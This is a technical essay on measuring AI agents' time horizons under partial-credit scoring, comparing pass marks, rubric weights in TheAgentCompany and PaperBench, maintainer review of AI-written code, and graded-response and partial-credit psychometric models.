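The four rules without a pass mark give horizons that differ by a factor of four. The difference would be smaller in a real suite with many ungraded tasks, but we don't know which rule METR used, so we can't tell how much of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extra hour comes from that rule. Dividing by the human average would at least keep scores tied to human performance, since a score of 1 would mean what a pass means now.

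### Horizons from overall benchmark percentages

In July 2025, METR estimated horizons in other fields, such as science questions, math contests and computer use, from published benchmark results. Many benchmarks publish only one overall percentage per model, which isn't enough to estimate both $h$ and $\beta$. In these cases METR fixed the slope at its average on METR's own suite and chose the $h$ that satisfies

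$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma\bigl(\beta(\log h - \log t_i)\bigr) = s$$

where $s$ is the model's overall score and $t_1, \dots, t_N$ are the estimated human times of the benchmark's $N$ tasks. For multiple-choice questions, METR also allowed for lucky guesses.

This equation is the first of the standard fit's two conditions, with equal weights. It gives the same answer whether $s$ is a pass rate or a mean graded score.

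METR does not identify any of the outside benchmarks as giving partial credit. Several clearly have right-or-wrong answers, including GPQA, which uses multiple-choice science questions, and the AIME math contest, which has whole-number answers. The cross-domain results therefore don't provide a second test of continuous scoring. But anyone who applies the method to a benchmark with partial credit will get a horizon based on average credit, which isn't comparable with METR's main figures.

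On METR's own suite, horizons calculated from overall success rates, without task-level results, were always within a factor of two of the original ones and usually within 25%. Switching to graded scores changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon by about as much as the largest of these differences.

METR also used one continuous measurement, the average distance that Tesla's self-driving software covers before the driver has to take over. METR converted distance to driving time and counted an hour without a takeover as success on a one-hour task. If takeovers happen at a constant rate and the average time between them is $k$, the chance of driving for a time $t$ without one is $e^{-t/k}$. This equals one half at $t = k\log 2$, so an average of 60 minutes gives a 50% horizon of about 42 minutes. At 60 minutes, the chance of success is 37%. METR could convert the average to a success rate because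 it assumed a distribution for the time between takeovers.

### Two meanings of a 50% horizon

With pass marks, the curve predicts that an agent will reach the required standard in half of its runs on tasks at its 50% horizon, while with continuous scoring it predicts only an average score of 0.5. On METR's suite, that average combines partial credit on graded tasks with success rates on the rest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons of one hour with pass marks and two hours with continuous scoring therefore measure different things, and the longer figure is not a correction of the shorter one.

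No general conversion factor exists either. If an agent's mean score on a task is $m$, its pass rate at a mark $c$ between 0 and 1 can be anywhere in the range

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{m-c}{1-c}\right) \;\le\; P(y \ge c) \;\le\; \min\left(1,\ \frac{m}{c}\right)$$

The upper limit holds because every passing run contributes at least $c$ to the mean. The lower limit holds because failing runs score less than $c$ and passing runs at most 1, so a mean above $c$ requires some passes. For a mean of 0.5 and a pass mark of 0.9, the pass rate can be anything from zero to 56%. At 56%, a single eight-hour task with a slope of 0.87 implies a horizon of about ten hours, while at zero it implies no positive horizon. Narrowing this range requires knowing how the scores are distributed, not just their mean.

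## Checkpoint and rubric scores: what partial credit stands for

RE-Bench scores measure how far a result has moved from a starting solution toward a reference solution. Many other agent tasks have no such quantity, so their designers split the task into pieces and give credit for each piece the agent gets right. The meaning of a score of 0.5 then depends on which pieces they chose and how they weighted them, and on one well-known benchmark of this kind, a single run cannot score 0.5.

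### Points for checkpoints

Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, built a simulated software company in which agents browse internal websites, write code and message simulated coworkers. Each of its 175 tasks has several checkpoints, worth a fixed number of points each. The partial score of a run is

$$S_{\text{partial}} = 0.5\cdot\frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points available}} + 0.5\cdot S_{\text{full}}$$

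where $S_{\text{full}}$ is 1 if the run passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise.

In one task, the agent has to manage a two-week work cycle, or sprint, for a software project. Xu and colleagues describe a run with these results:

| Checkpoint | Points earned | Points available |
|---|---|---|
| Move unfinished issues to the next sprint | 2 | 2 |
| Notify the people assigned to them | 1 | 1 |
| Copy the code and measure its test coverage | 1 | 2 |
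| Write and share a summary report | 0 | 2 |
| Revise the report after the manager's feedback | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 8 |

The score is 0.5 × 4/8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25, which matches the figure Xu and colleagues give. With seven of the eight points, the score would be about 0.44. The eighth point completes the task and would raise the score to 1, so it adds nine times as much as any earlier point.

An unfinished run always scores below 0.5 and a finished one always scores 1, so any pass mark from 0.5 to 1 gives the same pass rate. However, the score no longer matches the share of the work done, since a run with half the points gets a quarter of the credit.

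### A weighted tree of requirements

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) had agents replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. For each paper, the researchers worked with one of its authors to break the replication into a tree of ever smaller requirements. The smallest ones, called leaves, number 8,316 across the 20 papers. A language model grades each leaf as 1 or 0, and every requirement above the leaves gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it. The score at the root of the tree is the replication score.

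In the tree for one reinforcement learning paper, a leaf requires code that sorts rewards into 32 bins. Its grade counts toward the requirement for the encoder network, then toward the larger network that contains the encoder, the model architecture, the implementation of the methods, and the replication of the whole paper. At each level, the requirement has a share of the weight among its siblings, and the product of these shares is the leaf's share of the final score.

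A small invented tree shows the arithmetic. It has three branches, for code, execution and results, with weights of 3, 1 and 2.

| Leaf | Share of its branch | Branch's share of the total | Leaf's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code for the model is correct | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Code for the training is correct | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| The experiments run | 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| The main result matches | 3/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
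| A secondary result matches | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/12 |

Submission A has correct code for both the model and the training, but its experiments don't run. Submission B has correct code for the model but a mistake in the training code, so its experiments run but give the wrong results. Both score 1/3 + 1/6 = 0.5, even though A may be one small fix away from a full replication and B's results shouldn't be trusted.

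### Changing only the weights

The next table keeps the two submissions as they are and changes the weights of the three branches.

| Weights for code, execution and results | Submission A | Submission B | Fully complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Neither |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.33 | 0.56 | Neither |
| 5, 1, 1 | 0.71 | 0.62 | Neither |
| 3, 1, 6 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Neither |

B scores higher than A with equal weights, but lower when code counts for more. The ranking can depend on the weights in this way whenever each of two submissions meets a requirement that the other misses. A submission scores higher under all positive weights only if it meets every requirement the other meets and at least one more.

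The last column is the same for every set of weights. If the score is $\sum_k w_k x_k$, with positive weights that add up to 1 and each $x_k$ either 0 or 1, it equals 1 only when every $x_k$ is 1. The pass rate at full completion therefore doesn't depend on the weights, but the pass rate at a lower mark can. *AgencyBench* (2026) counts a task as passed if its score is at least 60%. At that mark, both submissions would pass with weights of 5, 1 and 1 but fail with the other three sets.

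The choice of weights can greatly change a time horizon estimate. If all of an agent's runs on an eight-hour task looked like submission A, continuous scoring with a slope of 0.87 would imply a horizon of eight hours under the first weighting, 23 hours under the third and three hours under the fourth.

PaperBench's own results are about as sensitive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average score in the main experiment, 21.0%. It scored 35.4% on code requirements, 1.8% on execution and 0.7% on matching results. Starace and colleagues point out that a rubric could consist of result requirements alone, because matching the results replicates the paper by definition. They included the other two types so that scores would rise gradually as agents improve. Counting only results would have cut the best score to under 1%. No run would have counted as fully complete either way, since none in their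 tables scored above 68%.

### What adding points assumes

Adding points only makes sense if a point stands for the same amount of something wherever an agent earns it. PaperBench explicitly weights requirements by importance rather than difficulty. TheAgentCompany's points are also meant to reflect each checkpoint's significance, but they partly reflect difficulty too. In a task to set up a database server, an agent earns one point for copying the code, three for building the program and two for launching the server. Building earns the most because it requires changing a configuration file, even though the user wants a running server.

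Time horizons are measured in human time, but neither of these units is. Copying the code takes a single command but earns a sixth of the points. If designers weighted each checkpoint by how long a skilled person needs for it, half credit on an eight-hour task would represent about four hours of work. Starace and colleagues collected no times for individual requirements, and Xu and colleagues did not time people on their tasks at all.

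A weighted sum also rewards easy early steps. In another of TheAgentCompany's tasks, an agent earns one of five points for opening the right page of a project management site. If nearly every agent completes such steps, the points raise all scores without separating strong agents from weak ones. *OSWorld 2.0*, a benchmark of long tasks on a desktop computer, avoids some of these easy points by scoring only the computer's final state, so a step earns credit only if it has a lasting effect.

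The third assumption is that success in one place can make up for failure in another. This is reasonable for a report with ten independent sections, but building a server doesn't make up for failing to launch it. Where later steps depend on earlier ones, an agent can also lose many points for a single mistake. Starace and colleagues list each requirement after the ones it depends on, but their trees don't show which ones those are. An agent whose code crashes at the start fails all the result requirements, so thousands of leaves provide much less evidence than the same number of independent requirements would.

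Designers can reasonably disagree about all of these choices. Starace and colleagues say that many other versions of their rubrics would be "no less valid". A score of 0.5 therefore depends on the rubric as well as the submission, and it does not mark a common halfway point across tasks with different rubrics.

### Full and partial completion side by side

Several recent evaluations report both partial-credit and pass-or-fail results. *RSIAgent* (2026), for example, calculates the average score and the share of tasks with full credit from the same task scores. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) does the same for its 108 tasks, which have an average of 27 checkpoints and take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours.

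The table compares OSWorld 2.0's results with TheAgentCompany's. OSWorld 2.0 reports the plain average share of points, while TheAgentCompany reports an average that reserves half the credit for completing the task. Each column can be calculated from the other two, so the table gives both measures for both benchmarks.

| Benchmark and model | Tasks fully completed | Average share of points | Average with half reserved for completion |
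|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0: Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 37.7% |
| OSWorld 2.0: Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 33.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0: GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 31.3% |
| TheAgentCompany: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.3% | 48.3% | 39.3% |
| TheAgentCompany: Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.4% | 26.6% | 19.0% |
| TheAgentCompany: GPT-4o | 8.6% | 24.8% | 16.7% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both earn nearly half the points on their benchmarks, but GPT-5.5 completes 13% of its tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro completes 30%. Their scores are close because GPT-5.5 earns more partial credit, averaging 42% of the points on unfinished tasks compared with 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

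The scoring formula also affects the ranking. GPT-5.5 scores slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.7 on the plain share of points, but lower when half the credit depends on completion.

The gap between partial scores and full completions is wider on longer tasks. On OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 fully complete 20% to 24%. On tasks longer than 163 minutes, none of the models compared fully completes any, though partial scores stay high. A success curve fitted to full completions would put the 50% horizon below the shortest group of tasks. A curve fitted to partial scores would be much flatter and stay close to 50% over a wide range of lengths, so small changes in the weights could change the horizon a lot.

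### The value of unfinished work

The case for a pass mark is that users often need a finished result. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent files an expense claim using receipts, bank records and an earlier report. While it works, an email arrives that changes the claim. An agent that misses the email could still meet most checkpoints, but the employee would have an incorrect claim in the system, which may take longer to correct than filing it from scratch.

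Unfinished or careless work can also do harm, which a sum of positive points can't reflect. On another task, an agent uploaded a project's code but exposed a secret access key in one of the files. OSWorld 2.0 tests for such side effects in separate safety checks.

OSWorld 2.0 abandoned the original OSWorld's pass-or-fail scoring because requiring full completion gives a near miss the same score as no progress.

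As with the early models on RE-Bench, partial scores can show improvement before agents begin to finish tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completes nine of the 108 tasks and MiniMax M3 completes five. That gap could easily be chance, but on average they earn 41.5% and 22.3% of the points. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) collected tasks from professionals in 55 fields, and the average rate of full completion on its hardest tier is below 1%.

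Partial scores predict completion less reliably. Three configurations on OSWorld 2.0 earned an average of 49.1% to 49.5% of the points, but completed 14, 15 and 20 tasks. The differences in completed tasks are small enough to be partly chance. Still, OSWorld 2.0 found that using more computation mostly raised partial credit, and that Claude's advantage over GPT-5.5 came from turning progress into finished tasks.

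Grading errors are another problem with requiring full completion of a detailed rubric. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 1% of correct leaves, independently of each other. A perfect submission would then get a perfect score only half the time on PaperBench's shortest rubric, which has 69 leaves, and less than 2% of the time on a rubric of average length, which has 416. The same errors would lower its graded score by only one percentage point. PaperBench's automatic grader is much less accurate, agreeing with human graders on about 83% of leaves.

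People may not reach full completion either. On three of the papers, the best of three attempts by machine-learning PhDs averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work. METR's HCAST rule requires a target that at least one person has reached, so a pass mark of 100% would probably be unusable for these tasks. The RE-Bench rule, which uses the average human score after a fixed time, would still work, but Starace and colleagues continued only the best attempt on each paper past the first week.

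### Code that passes the tests but isn't usable

So far, the disagreement has been about where on a scale to put the pass mark. The scale may also leave out part of what makes a result useful. If so, even a perfect score wouldn't show that the result is useful.

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) compares two ways of grading the same code. METR gave 18 issues (requests for a fix or a new feature) from two large open-source projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The issues had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed all the developers' tests in 38% of runs, with a 95% interval of ±19 percentage points. This is close to the 44% predicted for tasks of that length by a success curve with a one-hour horizon and a slope of 0.87, so judged by these tests, the issues were about as hard as METR's own tasks.

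METR's staff then reviewed one run on each of 15 issues, looking for five kinds of problem. They considered a run's code usable only if it had none of these problems, and no run met that standard.

| Problem | 11 runs that failed the tests | 4 runs that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
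| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other weaknesses in code quality | 64% | 50% |

If each problem avoided earned equal partial credit, the runs that passed the tests would average 35% and the others about 17%. Most of that difference comes from the main function, which the tests already check. The two groups did about equally badly on the other four criteria.

METR also estimated how long a person would need to make the code usable, which measures partial credit in the same unit on every task. The average was 42 minutes for all 15 runs and 26 minutes for the four that passed the tests. The original developers needed 1.3 hours, so the unfinished code from those four runs could have saved roughly two-thirds of the work. METR calls these estimates very rough, and they don't appear to include the time a person would spend finding the problems.

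The sample is too small for a precise conclusion. With no usable result in 15 runs, the true rate of usable results could still be as high as about 20%, and four runs are very little evidence of how often code that passes the tests is usable. The reviewers were METR staff rather than the projects' developers, and both projects have unusually high standards.

METR (2026) followed up in March with a larger study of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues that grades solutions by running tests. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to 95 issues from three projects. The five models that wrote the solutions ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers which solutions were AI-written. It counted every solution that failed the tests as rejected.

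To allow for inconsistent judgments, METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, a model with 34% of its solutions accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance rates were still 24 percentage points (standard error 2.7) below test pass rates. About half of the solutions that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

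Changing the tests' pass mark could not correct this, because the rejected solutions had already passed every test. The maintainers also rated how close each solution was to being acceptable, from 0% to 100%. When METR counted ratings above 80% as passes, allowing solutions that still needed some work, the unadjusted gap fell only from 35 points to 24.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI describes an issue in SWE-bench Verified where many valid solutions fail because the tests require a function with a specific name, which a solution doesn't need. METR checked for such errors in a small sample and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one of 27 issues. Correcting for that rate barely changed the results.

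METR fitted success curves to both sets of judgments, which gave these 50% horizons:

| Model | Passing the tests | Accepted by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, scoring by maintainers' decisions instead of tests divides the horizon by about six, a much larger change than the doubling from continuous scoring for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The exact figures are uncertain because SWE-bench gives human times only as broad ranges and many of the horizons fall outside the task lengths that the data cover well. The maintainers' column also appears to use unadjusted decisions, which makes the horizons lower than if METR had adjusted for the 32% of human solutions that the maintainers rejected. METR considers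 the difference in horizon length robust but draws no conclusion about whether horizons grow more slowly by the maintainers' standard.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their code after a review. METR therefore does not interpret the rejections as a fundamental limit on what the models can do. Many of the solutions might have become acceptable after one round of comments, but a yes-or-no decision does not separate those from solutions that need a complete rewrite. To make that distinction, reviewers would have to grade the solutions, for example on the four-level scale METR has used for pull requests (proposed code changes).

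## Pull requests graded on four levels: graded-response and partial-credit models

METR used this four-level scale in an experiment described in an appendix to its 2025 paper (Kwa et al.). It ran GPT-4o, the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on five recent issues from one of its code repositories. The repository's maintainers then graded the solutions as if they were reviewing a colleague's pull request. Merging a pull request means adding it to the project's code.

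| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Wrong, and needs a fundamental rewrite |
| 0.25 | Needs minor changes before merging |
| 0.75 | Has small flaws but could be merged |
| 1 | Could be merged as it is |

One issue asked for two unrelated changes, so Kwa and colleagues split it into two tasks, for a total of six. The table gives each model's average grade, with the number of runs in parentheses, and the time a maintainer needed.

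| Task | Maintainer's time | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 0.35 (5) | 0.45 (5) | 0.875 (6) |
| Issue 8 | 20 min | 0 (5) | 0 (5) | 0 (5) |
| Issue 9, first part | 235 min | 0 (5) | 0 (5) | 0 (5) |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 min | 0 (5) | 1.0 (5) | 0.85 (5) |
| Issue 10 | 20 min | 0 (5) | 0 (5) | 0 (5) |
| Issue 11 | 5 min | 0.02 (12) | 0 (11) | 0 (8) |
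| Average of the six tasks | | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

The obvious pass mark is 0.75, the lowest grade at which a maintainer would merge the code. The averages don't show how many runs reached it. GPT-4o's five runs on Issue 1 earned 1.75 points in total. The grades could have been one 0.75 and four 0.25s, which is a pass rate of 20%, or a 1, a 0.75 and three zeros, which is 40%. With a pass mark of 0.25, the first set would have a pass rate of 100% and the second would still have 40%.

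METR also had outside contractors work on some of the issues, and graded their solutions on the same scale. Contractors took 81 minutes on Issue 1 and 69 on a variant of the second part of Issue 9, and both solutions earned a 1. Issue 11 took 93 minutes and earned a 0.75, and Issue 8 took 113 minutes and earned a 0.25. Kwa and colleagues conclude that contractors need 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, and that the AI models' results fit the contractors' times better. But these times are for solutions of different quality. The contractor on Issue 8 spent 113 minutes on code that still needed changes, so a mergeable solution would have taken longer. HCAST's rule would discard this attempt as a failure, while a statistical model with several grades could use it as evidence of how long a 0.25 takes.

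The usefulness of the grades also depends on the reviewers. Kwa and colleagues report correlations of 88% to 91% between maintainers' grades, but only 50% to 60% between contractors' grades. Grades can be highly correlated without being identical. If one reviewer grades three solutions 0, 0.25 and 0.75 and another grades them 0.25, 0.75 and 1, the correlation is 93% although they never agree. With a pass mark of 0.75, the first reviewer passes one solution and the second passes two. Maintainers were also faster, averaging 3.5 minutes per solution compared with the contractors' 8.

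### A success curve for each grade

Fumiko Samejima introduced the graded response model in 1969 for test answers that can earn partial credit. It treats the grades as a series of pass marks and gives each one its own curve. Adapting it to time horizons takes one change to METR's formula:

$$P(\text{grade} \ge k) = \sigma\bigl(\beta\,(\log h - \log t_k)\bigr)$$

Here $t_k$ is the human time needed to reach grade $k$, so a task has one human time for each grade above zero. With only one such grade, this is METR's usual success curve.

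As an invented example, let the agent's horizon $h$ be 40 minutes and its slope $\beta$ be 0.8. Suppose a person needs 10 minutes to reach a grade of 0.25 on an issue, 40 minutes to reach 0.75, and 80 minutes to reach 1.

| Grade | Human time to reach it | Chance of this grade or higher | Chance of exactly this grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 10 min | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 40 min | 0.50 | 0.14 |
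| 1 | 80 min | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Each entry in the last column is the difference between neighboring entries in the column before it. Half of the runs score at least 0.75 and 36% score 1, so 14% score exactly 0.75. The expected score is 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.14 + 1 × 0.36, or about 0.53.

If the human times are right, the pass mark no longer affects the expected horizon. The next table shows the horizon implied by binarizing these results at each possible mark, first using the human time for that mark and then using the full 80 minutes for every mark.

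| Pass mark | Pass rate | Horizon with the matching human time | Horizon with 80 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 40 min | 5 h 20 min |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 40 min | 80 min |
| 1 | 0.36 | 40 min | 40 min |

Continuous scoring has no matching human time. With a mean score of 0.53 and a human time of 80 minutes, it gives a horizon of 93 minutes.

To fit the model, an analyst looks for the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed grades most probable. With the slope held fixed, the best $h$ satisfies

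$$\sum_{\text{runs}} \bigl[\,1 - P(\text{grade} \ge g) - P(\text{grade} \ge g^{+})\,\bigr] = 0$$

where $g$ is the grade a run received and $g^{+}$ is the next grade up. The first probability is 1 for a run graded 0, and the second is 0 for a run with the top grade. A run graded 0 therefore always contributes a negative amount, which pulls the estimate of $h$ down, and a run with the top grade always contributes a positive one.

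Suppose that of eight runs on the example issue, one is graded 0, three are graded 0.25 and four are graded 1. A pass mark of 0.25 gives a pass rate of 7/8 and a horizon of 114 minutes. Pass marks of 0.75 and 1 both give a pass rate of one half, but the horizons are 40 and 80 minutes respectively. The three estimates differ because there are only eight runs, even though each estimate uses the right human time. Fitting all the grades together gives a horizon of 69 minutes, with a 95% interval of about a factor of five in each direction.

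This model assumes that one horizon describes an agent at every grade, so the agent is equally likely to achieve any two results that take people equally long, such as a rough draft of a hard change and a polished version of an easy one. METR's other findings give reasons to doubt this. On RE-Bench, agents outperformed people at a time budget of two hours but did worse at 32 hours. In METR's review of code by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solutions that passed the tests still lacked documentation and tests of their own. An agent like that compares better with people at a grade of 0.25 than at a grade of 1.

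An analyst can check the assumption by estimating a separate horizon at each pass mark, using the human times for that mark. If the horizon at the strict mark is much shorter than the others, the analyst needs to report the agent's horizon separately for each grade.

### Odds between neighboring grades

The partial credit model, which Geoff Masters published in 1982, compares each grade only with the one just below it. If $P_k$ is the chance of receiving exactly grade $k$, with the grades numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, then

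$$\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = e^{\theta - b_k}$$

where $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability and $b_k$ is called a step parameter. Multiplying these ratios together gives the chance of each grade relative to grade 0. With three grades, the chances are in the proportions

$$1 \;:\; e^{\theta-b_1} \;:\; e^{2\theta-b_1-b_2}$$

and dividing each term by the sum of all three turns them into probabilities.

All items have the same slope in this version. Muraki's *A Generalized Partial Credit Model* (1992) gave each item its own slope $a$ by replacing $\theta - b_k$ with $a(\theta - b_k)$. Muraki fitted both versions to 3,679 eighth graders' answers to 16 math questions, four of which had more than two score levels. Adding the 16 slopes lowered the usual measure of misfit (minus twice the log-likelihood) by 940, while chance alone would lower it by about 16.

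A horizon version would set the odds of grade $k$ against grade $k-1$ to $(h/s_k)^\beta$. The step time $s_k$ is the horizon at which an agent would be equally likely to receive either grade, not the time a person needs to reach grade $k$. In the earlier example, the human times were 10, 40 and 80 minutes, but with the same slope of 0.8, an agent with a 40-minute horizon has the grade probabilities in the table above if the step times are about 39, 87 and 12 minutes.

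The step times are out of order because few runs stop at 0.75. An agent that does better than 0.25 usually reaches 1, so the last step looks easy. Muraki points out that step parameters don't have to be in order, and that when two steps are reversed, the grade between them is never the most likely. On one math question, 64% of students received the lowest grade, 35% the highest, and only 1% the grade between them. In Samejima's model the thresholds must be in order, as human times must be, because nobody can reach a high grade before reaching a lower one.

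Neither model uses the numbers METR assigned to its grades. The graded response model uses only their order, and the partial credit model counts them as 0, 1, 2 and 3. If METR had called the middle grades 0.4 and 0.8 instead of 0.25 and 0.75, both models would still give the same horizon. But the mean score in the example would rise from 0.53 to 0.57, and continuous scoring with a human time of 80 minutes would give a horizon of 116 minutes instead of 93. Muraki notes that the true distances between grades are generally unknown in advance, which is a good reason not to let a result depend on them. Checkpoint and rubric scores would have the same advantage if they were first reduced to a few ordered levels, though choosing the levels would still require judgment.

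Continuation ratio models suit work that has to happen in sequence. They give the chance of completing each step for those who have completed all the earlier ones (Penfield, 2014, *An NCME Instructional Module on Polytomous Item Response Theory Models*). They would fit TheAgentCompany's database server task, where an agent can't launch a server it hasn't built. They are less natural for pull requests, because a reviewer gives a single overall grade.

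### What happens when grades are merged

Under the graded response model, the probability of reaching any pass mark follows a logistic curve, and the curves for all pass marks have the same slope. An analyst can therefore convert graded data to pass or fail at any mark and fit METR's usual logistic curve without contradicting the original model.

The partial credit model doesn't allow this. With three grades and a pass mark at grade 1, the odds of passing are the sum of the last two terms in the proportions above. Taking the logarithm gives

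$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{grade} \ge 1) = \theta - b_1 + \log\bigl(1 + e^{\theta - b_2}\bigr)$$

where the logit is the log-odds. In an ordinary logistic curve, the logit is a straight line in $\theta$. Here its slope is $1 + \sigma(\theta - b_2)$, which rises from 1 for weak test-takers to 2 for strong ones. A weak test-taker who passes has almost always received grade 1, one step above failing. A strong one has usually received grade 2, so each gain in ability counts twice, once for each step. With a pass mark at grade 2 the slope is $2 - \sigma(\theta - b_1)$, which falls from 2 to 1.

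The bend changes the ratio between time horizons at different success rates. Suppose the partial credit model is true with $\beta$ = 0.8 and both step times on every task equal the task's human time. An agent's 50% horizon is then 3.2 times its 80% horizon if the pass mark is grade 1, and 3.9 times if it is grade 2. Under the graded response model with the same slope, the ratio is 5.7 for either pass mark.

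Psychometricians disagree about whether this counts against the partial credit model. Jansen and Roskam (1986), in *Latent Trait Models and Dichotomization of Graded Responses*, argue that grades divide a continuous scale arbitrarily, so a measurement should not depend on how many grades the designer chose. They show that the Rasch family of models, which includes the partial credit model, fails this requirement unless its parameters meet a special condition. They therefore question the value of these models for graded answers.

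Andrich (1995), in *Models for Measurement, Precision, and the Nondichotomization of Graded Responses*, accepts the mathematics but draws the opposite conclusion. In a Rasch model, the probabilities reflect how precisely the data were collected. Merging two grades afterward discards some of that precision, so the merged data should no longer fit the model.

In an exchange published as *Rasch sensitivity and Thurstone insensitivity to graded responses* (Andrich and Wright, 1994), Wright describes respondents who don't distinguish consistently between neighboring grades. Merging those grades often improves the fit. Andrich replies that the model should reveal this, and that an analyst should stop merging once the remaining grades work. Samejima's type of model can accommodate any merging, so it doesn't reveal the problem. Andrich considers this a weakness that encourages careless grading.

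Andrich's test would help with the contractors' inconsistent grades in METR's experiment. If contractors can't reliably tell a 0.75 from a 1, an analyst should find that out before fitting four grades. The maintainers' grades are more consistent, and the line between 0.25 and 0.75 is meaningful because it separates code they would merge from code they wouldn't.

Jansen and Roskam's requirement matters more for time horizons, though, because most of METR's tasks return only a pass or a fail, and an analyst has to combine them with the graded ones. A program that returns 1 only if all tests pass has already merged every level of partial success with failure. If merging changed the shape of the curve, a task's place in the fit would depend on whether its designer recorded intermediate grades. The graded response model avoids this problem, and its thresholds correspond to human times that METR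 could measure. Andrich (1995) writes in *Distinctive and incompatible properties of two common classes of IRT Models* that the choice between the two kinds of model is "not simply a matter of preference". The partial credit model could still help METR decide how many grades its reviewers can use.

### What the extra grades are worth

The value of the extra grades depends on how far the agent is from the pass mark. Statisticians measure the precision of an estimate by its information, which is roughly one divided by the variance. For a pass-or-fail run with chance $p$ of success, the information about $\beta \log h$ is $p(1-p)$. For a graded run it is

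$$I = \sum_k \frac{(P_k')^2}{P_k}$$

where $P_k'$ is the rate at which the chance of grade $k$ changes as $\beta \log h$ increases. The table applies both formulas to the issue from the earlier example, for agents with three different horizons.

| Agent's horizon | Pass mark 0.25 | Pass mark 0.75 | Pass mark 1 | All four grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 min | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 40 min | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
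| 5 h 20 min | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

For the agent with a 40-minute horizon, the four grades provide 22% more information than scoring pass or fail at the best pass mark, so eight graded runs give about as much information as ten pass-or-fail runs. Unlimited grades would raise the information only to 0.33. The gain from four grades is larger when the pass mark doesn't suit the agent. For the weakest agent, eight graded runs give about as much information as 15 runs binarized at 0.75.

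As in the clinical trials, no single pass mark suits every agent, so with graded scores METR does not have to guess which mark will suit the next model.

The two models give similar estimates of how much information is lost by merging grades. *Microstate Response Model* (Lee and Jo, 2026) derives a formula that covers the partial credit model. In that model, the information in a run is the variance of its grade when the grades are scored 0, 1, 2 and 3. The information lost by merging is the average variance within the merged groups. The next table compares the share of information lost under each model, using the grade probabilities for the 40-minute agent.

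| Pass mark | Loss under the graded response model | Loss under the partial credit model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 39% | 41% |
| 0.75 | 18% | 15% |
| 1 | 24% | 25% |

These gains apply to repeated runs of one task, so they do little to reduce the larger uncertainty from differences between tasks. Grades could help on tasks where agents come close to the pass mark without reaching it, but METR's own issues produced few such results. On three of the six tasks, all 15 runs received a 0, and on a fourth, 31 runs produced a single 0.25, so four grades add little to a pass or fail score on these tasks.

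### Human times, step parameters and few agents

METR would need a human time for each grade on a task, but its current records usually contain only one. HCAST testers stop when they reach the target, so METR knows when they finished but not when they passed each lower grade. In the pull request experiment, each contractor attempt gives one time and one grade. To get the missing times, METR could save a tester's work at regular intervals and have reviewers grade every version. At the maintainers' 3.5 minutes per grade, 16 versions from an eight-hour attempt would add almost an hour of reviewing.

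The alternative is to estimate the thresholds from the agents' results, as is usual in item response theory. This requires many parameters, and the table shows how many for an invented suite of 50 tasks, each with four grades.

| Model | Parameters for the tasks | Human times needed |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit model | 150 | 0 |
| Generalized partial credit model | 200 | 0 |
| Rating scale model | 53 | 0 |
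| Graded horizon model | 0 | 150 |
| Graded horizon model with shared ratios | 2 | 50 |

The rating scale model assumes that the distances between steps are the same on every item, so each item needs only one difficulty. Penfield reports that stable estimates require around 300 test-takers for the partial credit model and 200 or fewer for the rating scale model. Stanford AIMS Lab's page on RE-Bench lists 36 AI models. Eight runs of each would not count as 288 test-takers, because all runs of one AI model come from the same level of ability.

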